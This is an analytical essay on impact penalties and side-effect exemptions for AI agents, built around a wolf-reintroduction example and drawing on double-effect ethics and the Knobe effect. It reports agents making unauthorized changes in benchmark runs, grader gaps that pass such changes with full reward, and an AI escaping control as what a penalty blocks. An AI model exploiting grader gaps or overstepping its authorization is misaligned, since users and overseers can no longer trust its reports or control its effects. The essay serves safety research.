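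A more direct approach is to penalize harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the agent's objective as the expected outcome minus λ times a harm rate, which depends on how the action compares with a reference action. In one example, surgery might leave an early-stage patient worse off than a milder treatment would. The penalty counts only losses and, unlike relative reachability, concerns something people care about. It works in medicine because doctors broadly agree on which outcomes are worse for a patient. For a valley, the designer would first have to choose between outcomes for elk, hunters, willows and farmers.

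According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when testing the finished agent, not when training it. The tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* classify changes by whether they were authorized rather than whether they were gains or losses, so an unauthorized change counts as collateral damage even if it helps. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs included an unauthorized change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

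A list of permitted changes is practical for email and calendars, where the agent makes most of the important changes directly by writing, moving or deleting something. In the valley, the agent's only action might be to open the crate. If the park service had authorized that, the agent would pass the test whatever happened to the elk and the sheep.

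## Can the consequences of the goal be exempted?

A designer could keep the deviation measure and the general penalty on change but add specific loopholes for the change that people want, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest. In the valley, an ideal loophole would exempt the 1.9 units of goal and means effects, so that the penalty covers only the loss of sheep.

### Assuming the same message, or the same success

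Armstrong and Levinstein's basic penalty compares a world in which someone switched the AI on with a world in which the AI stayed off. To make the second world a real possibility, they send the start signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, so that it has a tiny chance of failing. They describe each world by a long list of broad features, V. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such description:

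penalty = max over V of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

Suppose the AI does nothing except send a message, O, such as a plan for the park rangers who will release the wolves. The simplest loophole adds the message to both sides:

penalty = max over V of |P(V | on, O) − P(V | off, O)|

When the AI is off, a separate machine sends a random message, so that the same message is possible in both cases. The penalty now compares rangers who follow the AI's plan with rangers who follow an identical plan that came up by chance. The wolves, elk and willows do the same in both cases, so they add nothing to the penalty. Unfortunately, the same is true of the sheep. An unguarded plan scores 3 and a guarded plan scores 2.9 at every λ, so the agent leaves the flocks unguarded. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the message itself remains unsafe. The penalty only blocks other kinds of influence, such as the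 AI escaping and running the valley itself.

Their more ambitious loophole assumes the same success instead of the same message. In their example, an AI gives stock market advice, and if its owners are ten times richer a year later, they announce that the advice was good. This announcement, A, replaces O in the formula. The penalty compares the owners getting rich on the AI's advice with their getting rich on a lucky random tip, and still counts anything else the AI does to the world. Rewarding the AI for the announcement would be dangerous, because the announcement is only loosely connected with what the owners want. Using it to choose the worlds for comparison is safer, because those worlds contain no AI to exploit that loose connection.

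In the valley, the announcement could be a survey team's report that the willows have recovered. How well this works depends on how the willows might have recovered without the agent.

Suppose wolves live in the next valley and have a 20% chance of arriving on their own, and the surveyors wrongly report a recovery once in 1,000 times. Without the agent, the willows would recover in 2,000 of 10,000 such valleys, and the surveyors would wrongly report a recovery in about eight more. Nearly all the valleys in the comparison would then have wolves, fewer elk and more willows, just like the valley after a release, so the 1.9 units of wanted change almost vanish from the penalty.

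If wolves can't reach the valley, the result is very different. Suppose the willows would recover only after a disease that halves the elk and strikes one valley in 10,000. The surveyors would still make about ten mistakes, so ten of the eleven valleys in the comparison would be as degraded as ever. A guarded release would then count as about 1.8 units on average, hardly less than without the loophole. With perfect surveyors, the comparison would be a valley with no wolves and half the elk dead of disease. A guarded release would count as 1.0 unit because of the wolves. Poisoning half the elk would count as only 0.3, for the sheep it kills, so the agent would prefer poison at every λ.

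Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want success without the AI to be not too unlikely, so that a world that succeeded by luck is not unusual. How success comes about may matter more than how probable it is. In another version of the stock example, the AI picks one stock out of a thousand. A random pick would be right only once in 1,000 times, but a lucky pick changes little else, so the comparison still makes sense. They call this kind of AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of a result that could have happened anyway.

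A park service could arrange something similar for the isolated valley. It could draw up 50 release plans and commit to choosing one by lottery if the agent failed to start. If ten of the plans would succeed, the chance of success without the agent is 20%, and every comparison valley has wolves in it. The drawback is that the park service must be willing to release wolves without the agent, under any of the 50 plans. People would then have already made the main decision, which is to release wolves, and the agent would only improve the chance of success.

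Even with a good comparison, the sheep are safe only if they usually survive when wolves arrive. If farmers hire herders whenever wolves arrive on their own, the comparison valleys keep all their sheep, and an unguarded release counts as 0.1. If farmers usually do nothing and lose a tenth of the flock, an unguarded release counts as almost nothing and a guarded one counts as 0.1. The agent then has two reasons not to guard the flocks.

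Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to get a large effect from two agents. In their example, a laser must be aimed at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI computes the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each one's penalty covers only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so a correct coordinate has no effect there and adds no penalty. Two agents could each supply half of a plan to release wolves in the same way. But the wolves would kill sheep in a world that neither penalty covers, so neither agent would have a reason to guard the flocks. The method also fails if the agents can observe the world, because an agent that has to act as if no wolves had been released, while watching wolves, is likely to behave unpredictably.

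### Pink cars and typical consequences

A simpler rule would exempt every consequence of the completed task. The AI that has to paint every car pink would then have no reason to obscure people's vision, because people noticing pink cars is a consequence of the task.

However, the rule allows too much. Suppose the AI paints the cars pink with microscopic machines that copy themselves, and the machines keep copying after the last car is painted until they have consumed every living thing. That is also a consequence of the completed task, so the rule would exempt it. The designer could exempt only the acceptable consequences, but would then have to specify which ones are acceptable, and penalizing change in general was meant to avoid this.

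One suggested fix exempts only the consequences shared by most ways of reaching the goal. Nearly every way of painting cars pink leads people to notice them, but very few ways end life on Earth. In this example, the fix correctly exempts the noticing but not the extinction, without having to judge either as good or bad.

Exempting typical consequences is less convincing when they are harmful. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should release as little radiation as possible, even if most shutdowns release some. The sheep raise a similar problem, because if most ways of bringing back wolves lead to some sheep deaths, the rule exempts those deaths as typical.

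The exemption also depends on how the designer counts the ways to reach the goal. Suppose the designer lists five ways to restore the willows: releasing wolves, shooting elk, poisoning elk, fencing the willows, and planting more willows than the elk can eat. Elk numbers fall in three of the five, so a fall in elk is typical and therefore exempt. If the designer lists wire, wooden and electric fences separately, elk numbers fall in only three of seven, and the fall is no longer exempt. Wolves arrive in only one of the ways on either list, so the penalty on them remains.

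Weighting each method by how often people use it would at least stop the count from depending on types of fence. It would also bring in some human judgment indirectly, since people tend to avoid methods whose results they can't accept. But the rule would exempt any harms people have become used to, including harms to someone else's flock.

### The causal descendants of the goal

Lindner and colleagues propose a more exact way to identify the consequences of a goal. They use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If the task is to reach a particular state, the goal's consequences are that state's "children" in the graph. The agent should leave those alone but may undo its other effects. Lindner and colleagues meant this to separate desirable from undesirable offsetting, but a designer could use the same graph to decide what the penalty applies to. Children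 are only direct effects, so the exemption should cover the goal and all its descendants, meaning everything the arrows from it eventually lead to.

The valley's graph has two branches:

- wolves → elk → willow
- wolves → sheep

If the designer writes the goal as "wolves established", the other three quantities are all descendants of the goal. The whole change is then exempt, with or without herders, so the agent releases the wolves at any λ and never guards the flocks, even if the wolves would kill every sheep in the valley.

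If the goal is "willow recovered", only willow and its descendants are exempt from the penalty. It still applies to the wolves (1.0), the elk (0.5) and the sheep (0.1), so an unguarded release counts as 1.6 and a guarded one as 1.5. The agent chooses a guarded release when λ is between 1 and about 1.93, compared with an upper limit of 1.53 without the exemption. Any berries, beavers and songbirds that the willows bring back no longer narrow this range. The improvement is modest. If guarding lowers the reward by 0.2, still no λ works. Poisoning the elk counts as 0.8, so the agent still prefers it to a guarded release at every λ.

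A designer could also exempt everything on the route from the agent's action to the goal. If the agent releases wolves, the route runs through wolves and elk to willow, so only the effect on the sheep is penalized. But the exemption covers any route that reaches the goal, however cruel. If the agent poisons the elk, their deaths are exempt too, and the penalty applies only to the 0.3 of the sheep that die with them.

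All of this assumes that the graph is right, and a single disputed arrow can change the result. Suppose an ecologist suspects that thick willows give wolves cover for attacks on sheep, and the designer adds an arrow from willow to sheep. The sheep variable is now a descendant of "willow recovered", so the exemption covers all sheep losses, including those unrelated to cover. The penalty is 1.5 with or without herders, so the agent stops guarding the flocks. Exempting only the losses caused by willow cover would avoid this, but that requires knowing how many sheep the wolves would have caught without it.

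Real food webs also contain loops. Elk eat willows, but more willows can feed more elk, which can feed more wolves, which can take more sheep. A standard causal graph can't contain a loop, so the designer has to draw separate nodes for each year. Willow in year 5 then affects elk in year 6, wolves in year 7 and sheep in year 8. Given enough time, almost everything in the valley is a descendant of almost everything else. If the willows recover in year 5, for example, the herders' sheep losses from year 8 onwards are descendants of the goal, and the agent can disregard them.

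The proposal also needs a distinct goal state, which rewilding usually lacks. If every year with healthy willows counts as part of the goal, the exemption starts in the first such year and soon covers most of the valley.

### A list of permitted changes

The most direct way to exempt the goal's consequences is to list the permitted changes and penalize all others. If the list includes wolves, elk and willow, the only penalized change in the valley is the loss of 0.1 of the sheep, which happens if the flocks are unguarded when the wolves are released. The agent then releases the wolves however high λ is, and guards the flocks at any λ above 1, as the designer wanted.

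But the list permits fewer elk however they die. The poison considered so far does badly under this penalty because it kills more sheep than unguarded wolves do. A poison that elk eat and sheep don't would incur a penalty of 0 and save the herders' wages, so the agent would choose it at every λ above zero. The list would also let the agent kill all the elk instead of half of them.

Programmers have met the same difficulty in much simpler settings. Software specifications separate the requested change, called the postcondition, from the requirement that nothing else changes, called the frame condition. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether the programs that grade AI agents on office and phone tasks enforce both. Abrich edited correct solutions by hand, omitting or altering requested work in some and adding an unrequested change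 to others. The graders rejected every run in which the requested work was actually missing or wrong, but they passed many with an extra change.

In one AppWorld task, an agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich's edited version sent the last request twice. The grader checked which database tables had changed, whether older requests were intact, and whether each new request matched an expected share. It didn't count the requests, so the duplicate passed. New payment requests were a permitted kind of change, just as a fall in elk numbers is in the valley.

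Corrected graders that checked counts rejected all six duplicates that Abrich had found in this and one other group of tasks, and accepted all six correct solutions. They also accepted an earlier run in which a real agent had started playing music nobody requested, because the new check covered only the number of songs in the queue. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the results show that such gaps exist but don't measure how often agents make changes the graders miss. Still, three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests on a set of tasks that includes the dinner task, and their formulas would give the duplicate full reward.

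A valley's list could set similar limits, requiring elk to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 and permitting elk deaths only when wolves cause them. This would rule out both the poison and the extermination, but someone would have to find the carcasses and establish what killed them. WorkArena, the other benchmark, shows how a check can fail for lack of evidence. A script on the page recorded any change to a form field outside the task, but the record normally disappeared when the agent submitted the form. When the grader checked only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field.

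Abrich suggests replacing the separate checks with one comparison between the whole final state and the expected one. The difficulty is handling data that may legitimately vary and tasks with several valid endings. That seems manageable for payment requests, but in a valley nearly everything legitimately varies, and there may be no expected final state to compare with.

A list also depends on a correct food web, because the designer must name the consequences in advance. If the measure also counts berries, beavers and songbirds, and each increases by 0.4, a guarded release counts as 1.2 even though everyone welcomes these increases. The agent would refuse the release at any λ above about 2.4. A designer can add beavers once somebody thinks of them, or have the agent ask people about changes that aren't on the list, but a self-regulating ecosystem is supposed to produce changes that nobody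 planned.

### How the wording of the goal moves the line

The same release, in the same valley, counts very differently under these exemptions.

| What is exempt | Unguarded release | Guarded release | Poisoning half the elk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| "Wolves established" and its descendants | 0 | 0 | doesn't reach the goal |
| "Elk halved" and its descendants | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
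| "Willow recovered" and its descendants | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| A list of wolves, elk and willow | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The three goals in the middle rows could all describe the same project. A ranger might write "wolves established" on the permit application and "willow recovered" in the annual report without noticing any difference. But the agent would give the sheep no value under the first wording and treat them as worth protecting under the second.

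The earlier a goal comes in the causal chain, the more of the resulting changes to the valley it exempts, including harmful ones. With a later goal, the penalty still applies to the means of reaching it. If a designer has to rely on a causal graph, the later goal is probably safer. Its main drawback is that the agent may refuse to act, but people will notice that, whereas they can miss a loss that an early goal exempts.

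### Does every exemption depend on human values?

Every exemption so far has given a wrong answer somewhere, and in each case the correction involved a judgment about which effects people would accept. That could just mean that nobody has found the right rule yet. But there is a more general argument that any adequate exemption has to use information about what people want:

1. A useful agent must be free to make some large changes.
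2. The agent must not be free to make every change of that size, because some would be disasters.
3. Two changes can be alike in everything except whether people want them.
4. A rule that takes no account of what people want treats such changes alike, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

So an exemption that is always right has to take account of what people want. This supports a similar view about impact measures, which Krakovna endorsed on AXRP.

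The wolf release illustrates the first premise, and the self-copying machines illustrate the second. Two hypothetical valleys with the same wolves, willows and sheep can illustrate the third. The residents of the first want to keep their sheep, while those of the second have decided to give up sheep farming and would be glad to see the flock go. Losing a tenth of the sheep is a harm in the first valley and a small convenience in the second, and no measurement of the animals or plants could reveal this difference. A rule could measure the residents' wishes, which are also facts about the world, but it would then be using human values, so this possibility doesn't support the opposite view.

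The argument's weak point is that it requires a value-free exemption to always be right. It proves that such an exemption must sometimes fail, but the failures might occur only in unusual cases. The SafeLife results give some hope of that, but a trophic cascade helps some people and hurts others, so a value-free rule is likely to fail often there.

If the conclusion is right, it seems to threaten the whole approach, because a penalty built from the designer's values might also contain the designer's mistakes.

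The usual reply is that a few value judgments may be enough, because the designer has to judge only which changes to permit. A designer who never thought about sheep would leave them off the list, and the penalty would still protect them. The designer's mistakes matter only where the list permits something harmful, such as a fall in elk numbers by any method. In the valley, the designer has to get three entries right instead of describing everything that shepherds, hunters and botanists care about.

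Naiff and Goel give several reasons why an agent could learn what people count as impact more easily than it could learn all their values. Its measure of impact has to be accurate only for small impacts, because for large ones it is enough that the agent turns back. Overestimates are fairly harmless, since they only make the agent too cautious. The measure can also use rough substitutes for what people care about. People would call the disappearance of the moon a large impact, even if they care less about the moon than about what would follow. People with opposite values can also agree on how large a change is. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful. Where people disagree, the agent could use the highest estimate anyone gives.

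A wolf release undermines most of these advantages, because the agent has to make a large change on purpose. If the measure overstates every change by 30%, an agent with λ = 1.2 no longer releases the wolves. Taking the highest estimate doesn't help either. Suppose the shepherd, the hunter and the botanist each judge impact by the animal or plant they care about. The hunter's estimate of 0.5 is the highest whether or not the agent guards the flocks, so guarding them doesn't lower the penalty and the agent leaves them unguarded.

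The advantages return once the designer exempts the large changes. With wolves, elk and willow exempted, the highest remaining estimate is the shepherd's, at 0.1 without herders and 0 with them. Overstating it by 30% only makes the agent guard the flocks at a slightly lower λ. So people can judge the few large changes and put them on a short list of exemptions, while a general penalty covers the many small ones.

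But people disagree about what belongs on the list. The shepherd, the hunter and the botanist may all accept that halving the elk population is a large change. The botanist wants it on the list and the hunter doesn't, and a better measure of impact would not settle their disagreement.

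## Which effects of a restoration are intended?

The shepherd, the hunter and the botanist disagree about which changes are acceptable, but they might agree about which ones the park service was trying to make. A designer could then exempt the intended effects and penalize the rest. Philosophers have long argued about the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it, and computer scientists have turned the distinction into definitions that a program could apply.

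### Goals, means and side effects

A goal effect is one that people want for its own sake. Any other effect of a wolf release is a means effect if preventing it would make the goal fail or fall short, and a side effect if the goal would be achieved just as fully without it. This classification doesn't depend on whether the effect is harmful.

| Effect of the release | Would the willows recover without it? | Class |
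|---|---|---|
| Willow recovery | – | goal effect |
| Elk deaths | no | means effect |
| Fear among elk | depends on the valley | means effect or side effect |
| Sheep deaths | yes | side effect |
| Fewer coyotes | yes | side effect |

The elk's fear is a means effect if the willows can recover only if the elk are afraid as well as fewer, and a side effect if the deaths alone are enough.

Wolves also kill coyotes and drive them off, but the willows don't depend on this. If the park also wanted more pronghorn, whose fawns coyotes eat, the decline in coyotes would become a means effect, even though nothing in the valley would be different.

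The test has to remove the change, not the animals. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) expresses a similar distinction in formal logic. Its informal version calls an effect a mere side effect if the goal is still achievable after removing the entities involved. That version works for a stone used to break a window, because the window would stay whole without the stone. But if someone removed every elk from the valley, the willows would recover, so it would wrongly count the elk deaths as a mere side effect. It fails here because it suits plans that make use of something, and this plan needs to get rid of elk.

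### The doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives. Joseph Mangan's version from 1949 has four conditions, which a wolf release can meet for the sheep but perhaps not for the elk:

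1. The action itself is good or at least indifferent. Opening a crate is indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one. The park service wants willows and would be glad if every sheep survived.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one. Dead sheep do nothing for the willows, but dead elk do.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect. The willows would have to be worth the loss of a tenth of the flock.

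The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people who cause a foreseen harm must try to minimize it, even if they have to give up some benefit. In the valley, this means paying the herders.

The doctrine permits some harms that serve as a means, such as amputating a limb to save a patient's life. The traditional prohibition covers grave harms such as killing an innocent person, so it rules out the wolf release only if killing an elk is comparably grave. A milder, secular version requires a stronger justification for a harm that is a means than for an equal harm that is a side effect.

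Either version conflicts with the exemptions in the previous section. A designer exempts the fall in elk because it is part of the plan, but under double effect, being part of the plan makes a harm harder to justify. So even a designer who could identify intended effects perfectly wouldn't know from that whether to penalize them less or more than other effects.

### The closeness problem

It is also hard to say what counts as part of the plan. For the willows to recover, fewer elk must browse them, but no elk have to die. The willows would recover just as well if half the elk wandered unharmed into the next valley. A ranger could therefore claim to intend only that fewer elk browse here, and merely to foresee that the others will die.

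Jonathan Bennett raised this problem with the example of a terror bomber who kills civilians to frighten a government into surrendering. The bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the surrender, so perhaps the bomber doesn't intend their deaths. McMahan (1994) warns in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that if people intend only what is strictly necessary for their ends, the doctrine will condemn very few killings.

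In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote Philippa Foot's example of a party of cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the exit. The cavers have dynamite, and could say that they want only to blast him out of the cave, not to kill him. *Plans and their Accomplishment* has a similar case, in which someone hired to shoot the first mammal they see in a zoo shoots the zookeeper, then pleads that they intended only to kill a mammal.

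One reply is that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, so the killing is a means after all. Wolves likewise reduce browsing partly by killing elk. McMahan objects that this reply also applies to killings that many defenders of the doctrine want to allow. For example, a defender whose only weapon against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower incapacitates the attacker by killing them, but followers of Aquinas hold that the defender need not intend the death.

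Foot considered counting anything very close to a person's aim as part of the aim, but saw that it would be hard to say how close is close enough. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, agrees that such a criterion is extremely difficult to specify. When a wolf has an elk by the throat, the elk's death is very close to the end of its browsing. If fear drives the elk onto poorer ground and it dies the following winter, the two are further apart, and it isn't obvious whether the death is still close enough to count as part of the aim.

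According to FitzPatrick's solution, as Pruss (2020) describes it, cavers who intend to blow the man to pieces also intend his death if they know that blowing him to pieces constitutes his death. This seems right for the cavers, but the answer is more complicated for a population, because a fall in elk numbers can consist of deaths, departures and calves that are never born. The ranger would intend the deaths only to the extent that the fall consists of them.

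Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the question of closeness by arguing that a harmful choice is harder to justify if the agent directly intends to affect the victims, whether or not the agent intends the harm. Such a choice presumes that the victims are available for the agent's purposes. The terror bomber makes this kind of choice because he intends to catch civilians in an explosion. In the valley, the plan works by having wolves hunt elk, so the elk are victims of this kind. The sheep are not, because the plan doesn't depend on anything happening to them.

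This fits the valley well, but McMahan points out that it also seems to condemn summoning someone for jury duty, which uses them for a purpose and restricts their liberty. Quinn therefore applies the rule only to acts that would violate a right whatever the intention. That excludes too much. If someone sends a rich uncle into a storm to close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him, the purpose is murderous but the request violates no right, so the rule doesn't apply. Nor does the rule protect the elk if they have no rights.

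Fischer and colleagues imagine that Jack lies to Sam to get him out of the library, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way to the coffeehouse. Jack meets Quinn's definition, though nobody would compare him to a terror bomber. Quinn could exclude Jack by counting only harms that come from the exact feature that served the agent's purpose, but this would also exclude the bomber, because the civilians only had to seem dead to serve his purpose, while the harm came from their actually dying. To exclude Jack and include the bomber, Quinn needs a standard of closeness again.

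*Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* compares several versions of the objection and concludes that the strongest may be an unsolved dilemma.

### A definition that a program could apply

Formal definitions of intention start from a test of whether the agent would still have a reason to act as it did if the effect were going to happen anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, applied this test to causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some variables determine others. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined it for AI agents.

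In the refined version, an agent that follows plan π intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y that meets two conditions:

1. For some alternative plan π′ that the agent could have followed, expected reward(π) ≤ expected reward(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π).
2. No smaller part of Y satisfies the same inequality.

The first condition means that the agent would have had no reason to prefer π if someone had guaranteed Y. The second excludes outcomes that aren't part of the agent's reason for preferring π. The full definition also specifies the chance circumstances in which each outcome is intended, and requires that set of circumstances to be as small as possible.

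Suppose that the agent earns 3 points if willow in the valley reaches 0.6, and that there is no impact penalty for now. Its plan is an unguarded release, and the alternative is to do nothing.

| What someone guarantees | Reward for doing nothing | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – |
| Wolves at 1.0 | 3 | yes |
| Elk at 0.5 | 3 | yes |
| Willow at 0.6 | 3 | yes |
| Sheep at 0.9 | 0 | no |
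| Fewer coyotes | 0 | no |

Guaranteeing both the willows and the loss of sheep would also give 3 points, but the willows alone are enough, so the second condition excludes the loss of sheep. The agent therefore intends the goal effect and the means effects but not the side effects. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path in the causal graph leads from its decision through that outcome to its reward, and no such path runs through the loss of sheep.

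The definition also determines whether the agent intends the elk's fear. If the willows need both fewer elk and frightened elk, guaranteeing either one alone earns nothing and guaranteeing both earns 3, so the agent intends both. If fewer elk are enough and fear alone is not, the agent doesn't intend the fear. If either is enough by itself, the agent intends each of them. A designer would need to know how the cascade works to know what the agent intends.

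The refinement is useful when the outcome depends on the weather. Suppose a release raises willow to 0.6 in normal years and 0.8 in wet ones, and that more willow earns more reward. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an outcome as intended only if it is the best one the agent considers possible, so the agent would intend only the recovery to 0.8. Under the later definition, the agent intends whichever recovery its release brings about.

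### Does the agent intend the death of each elk?

Suppose the valley has 1,000 elk, the willows recover once 500 have died, and the wolves kill 520. Any 500 of those deaths would be enough, and 499 would not. Each death belongs to some set of 500 that meets both conditions, so the agent intends each one. But it doesn't intend all 520 together, because that set is larger than necessary. This is odd, though a ranger might talk the same way about a cull that killed slightly too many elk.

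The result also depends on how the designer draws the graph, even when the events it describes are the same. If the graph runs from wolves to dead elk to less browsing to willow, death is on the path to the reward and the agent intends it. If the designer instead draws two arrows from "wolf catches elk", one to "elk stops browsing" and one to "elk dies", no arrows lead out of death, so the agent doesn't intend it.

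Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that the choice of variables affects what counts as intended in their own example, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one person and stops before reaching five others. The agent intends only the collision if the collision and the death are separate variables, but also intends the death if one variable covers both. They suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine the collision without the death. This may well be the best advice available, but whoever chooses the variables still has to solve the closeness problem.

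*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) develops a logic in which intending one thing doesn't commit an agent to intending another, even if the agent knows that the two are equivalent. This keeps foreseen side effects from counting as intended, but it moves away from Foot, who hoped to count the closest ones as intended.

### Using intention to decide what to penalize

If a designer exempted every effect the agent intends, the penalty would cover changes to sheep and coyotes but not to wolves, elk and willow. This is nearly the same as the earlier list of permitted changes. It would also exempt the deaths of any elk the agent poisons, because the agent intends those too. The definition identifies the agent's reasons for acting, which may differ from what its designer had in mind.

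The designer also has to leave the penalty out of the calculation. Once the penalty counts sheep, the sheep affect the agent's score and can become part of its reasons. At λ = 1.2, a guarded release scores 0.62 and an unguarded one 0.60. If someone guaranteed the sheep's safety, the unguarded release would score 0.72, so the agent that guards the flocks intends to keep the sheep alive, which is sensible. But when the alternative is an unguarded release, the agent doesn't intend the willows to recover, since they recover either way.

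Lawyers sometimes use a broader notion of intent. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. By their definition he doesn't intend to destroy the car, but the legal idea of indirect intent includes side effects that are almost certain. Under that standard, a park service that releases wolves beside unguarded flocks probably intends the loss of sheep, so a rule that exempts intended effects would exempt that loss too.

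The test can be run even on an agent whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". The model stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but kept trying when the user mentioned an apple instead. A park service could similarly tell a planning system that disease has already halved the elk population and see whether the system still recommends wolves.

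But behaviour can change for other reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that naming the explosive in English alerted the model to what it was translating, or made it weigh the harm differently.

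Researchers haven't agreed on a replacement. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a consensus definition of intention an open problem, while *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) still relies on Ward and colleagues' definition. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions are rewarded without learning what the actions cause. These agents have no causal model, so the paper suggests using their estimates of future reward to test for something like disappointment.

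### The chairman and the environment

If a formal definition depends on choices about the graph, a designer might prefer to ask ordinary people which effects the park service caused intentionally. An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggests that their answers would depend partly on which effects they dislike.

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a company chairman hears that a new program will increase profits and also affect the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment, only about profit, and starts the program. The program harms the environment in one story and helps it in the other. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it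 intentionally.

A second experiment with 42 people replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he did this intentionally, compared with 30% when it moved them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

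Knobe's samples were small, but the main result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successes. The larger of the two, Many Labs 2, found a bigger difference than the original (1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45). However, Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 16 new scenarios to 416 Iranian university students and didn't find the effect. With 26 students per scenario, the study should have been able to detect a difference as large as Knobe's, so the effect may depend on the story or the population.

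Psychologists and philosophers disagree about the cause. Knobe suggested that people's readiness to blame affects how they use the word "intentional". Others think people respond to broken norms, moral or not. Still others think people respond to the chairman's state of mind, since he ignored a reason not to act in one story and had no such reason in the other. Adams and Steadman accepted the finding about ordinary language but questioned what people's use of the word shows. For example, people might call the harm intentional simply because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman.

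If Knobe is right, people's judgments would not be a neutral way to separate intended effects from side effects. A shepherd might say that the park killed the sheep intentionally, while few people would say that it fed the bears intentionally, even though both are side effects of the same release. A penalty that exempts intended effects would then apply to the extra berries but not to the dead sheep. The doctrine of double effect has a related problem, because people may call a harm intended when they already disapprove of it, and then cite the intention as their reason for disapproving.

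Using a language model to classify the effects may not help, because models can share people's tendency to judge harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found little sign of this tendency in models that had only gone through initial training, but fine-tuning strengthened it in every model tested. People in the study rated harmful side effects 7.62 for intentionality, and helpful ones 4.47.

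A designer with a graph and a reward can still define intended effects without judging whether they are good or bad. The definition from Ward and colleagues does this, and it treats the two chairmen alike because neither gains anything from what happens to the environment. But many people would draw the line differently, and they might reasonably object if the definition excused the chairman who harmed the environment.

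### Does each elk count?

Conservationists agree that culling deer to save a wood involves killing them on purpose, but they disagree about whether the deaths are an acceptable means or a harm in their own right.

Conventional conservation mainly protects populations, species and ecosystems, and accepts some killing to do so. Compassionate conservation, a movement that began in the 2010s, wants conservationists to avoid deliberately harming any sentient animal. In *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* (2020), Wallach, Batavia and colleagues argue that sentient animals are persons in the ethical sense, so nobody should treat them merely as a means to other ends. An animal-welfare view also counts every death and injury as a harm, but allows a larger benefit to outweigh it.

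The best argument for killing is that refusing to kill can be worse for animals too. If an introduced predator is wiping out a native bird, sparing the predator means more birds die and the species may be lost permanently. Just Conservation's *The fatal flaws of compassionate conservation* adds that compassion is compatible with killing an animal humanely when this helps a species or its habitat survive.

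Wallach and colleagues reply that necessity alone doesn't justify killing. The argument also depends on the ethical premise that any action against nonhuman animals is appropriate if conservation requires it. Conservationists don't accept this premise for people, however much damage people do to native species, so they need to explain why it holds for other sentient beings. Wallach and colleagues also dispute that killing is necessary, because most lethal programs aren't based on evidence and some have made extinction more likely by disrupting relations between species.

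The demand for an explanation is fair and is the movement's best argument. But it doesn't tell a manager what to do when animals will die either way. Some critics argue that even an ethic of rights or virtue must permit deliberate killing in such cases. *The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* describes the movement as assuming that a compassionate person would only rarely harm animals for conservation, which leaves room for exceptions. Coghlan and Cardilini point out in *A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate* that neither side is uniform.

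In the valley, these views lead to different penalties for the same guarded release. The table's measure counts only losses, and the secular version of double effect counts a harm twice if it is a means.

| View of the elk deaths | Penalty units | When the agent releases wolves |
|---|---|---|
| An acceptable means | 0 | at any λ |
| A harm like any other | 0.5 | if λ is below 5.8 |
| Worse because they are a means | 1.0 | if λ is below 2.9 |
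| Forbidden as a means | – | never |

A bigger reward for willows could outweigh the middle two views, but not an absolute prohibition. Someone who strictly believes that animals are persons might still accept the release if the ranger intends only to reduce browsing, so the closeness problem matters here too.

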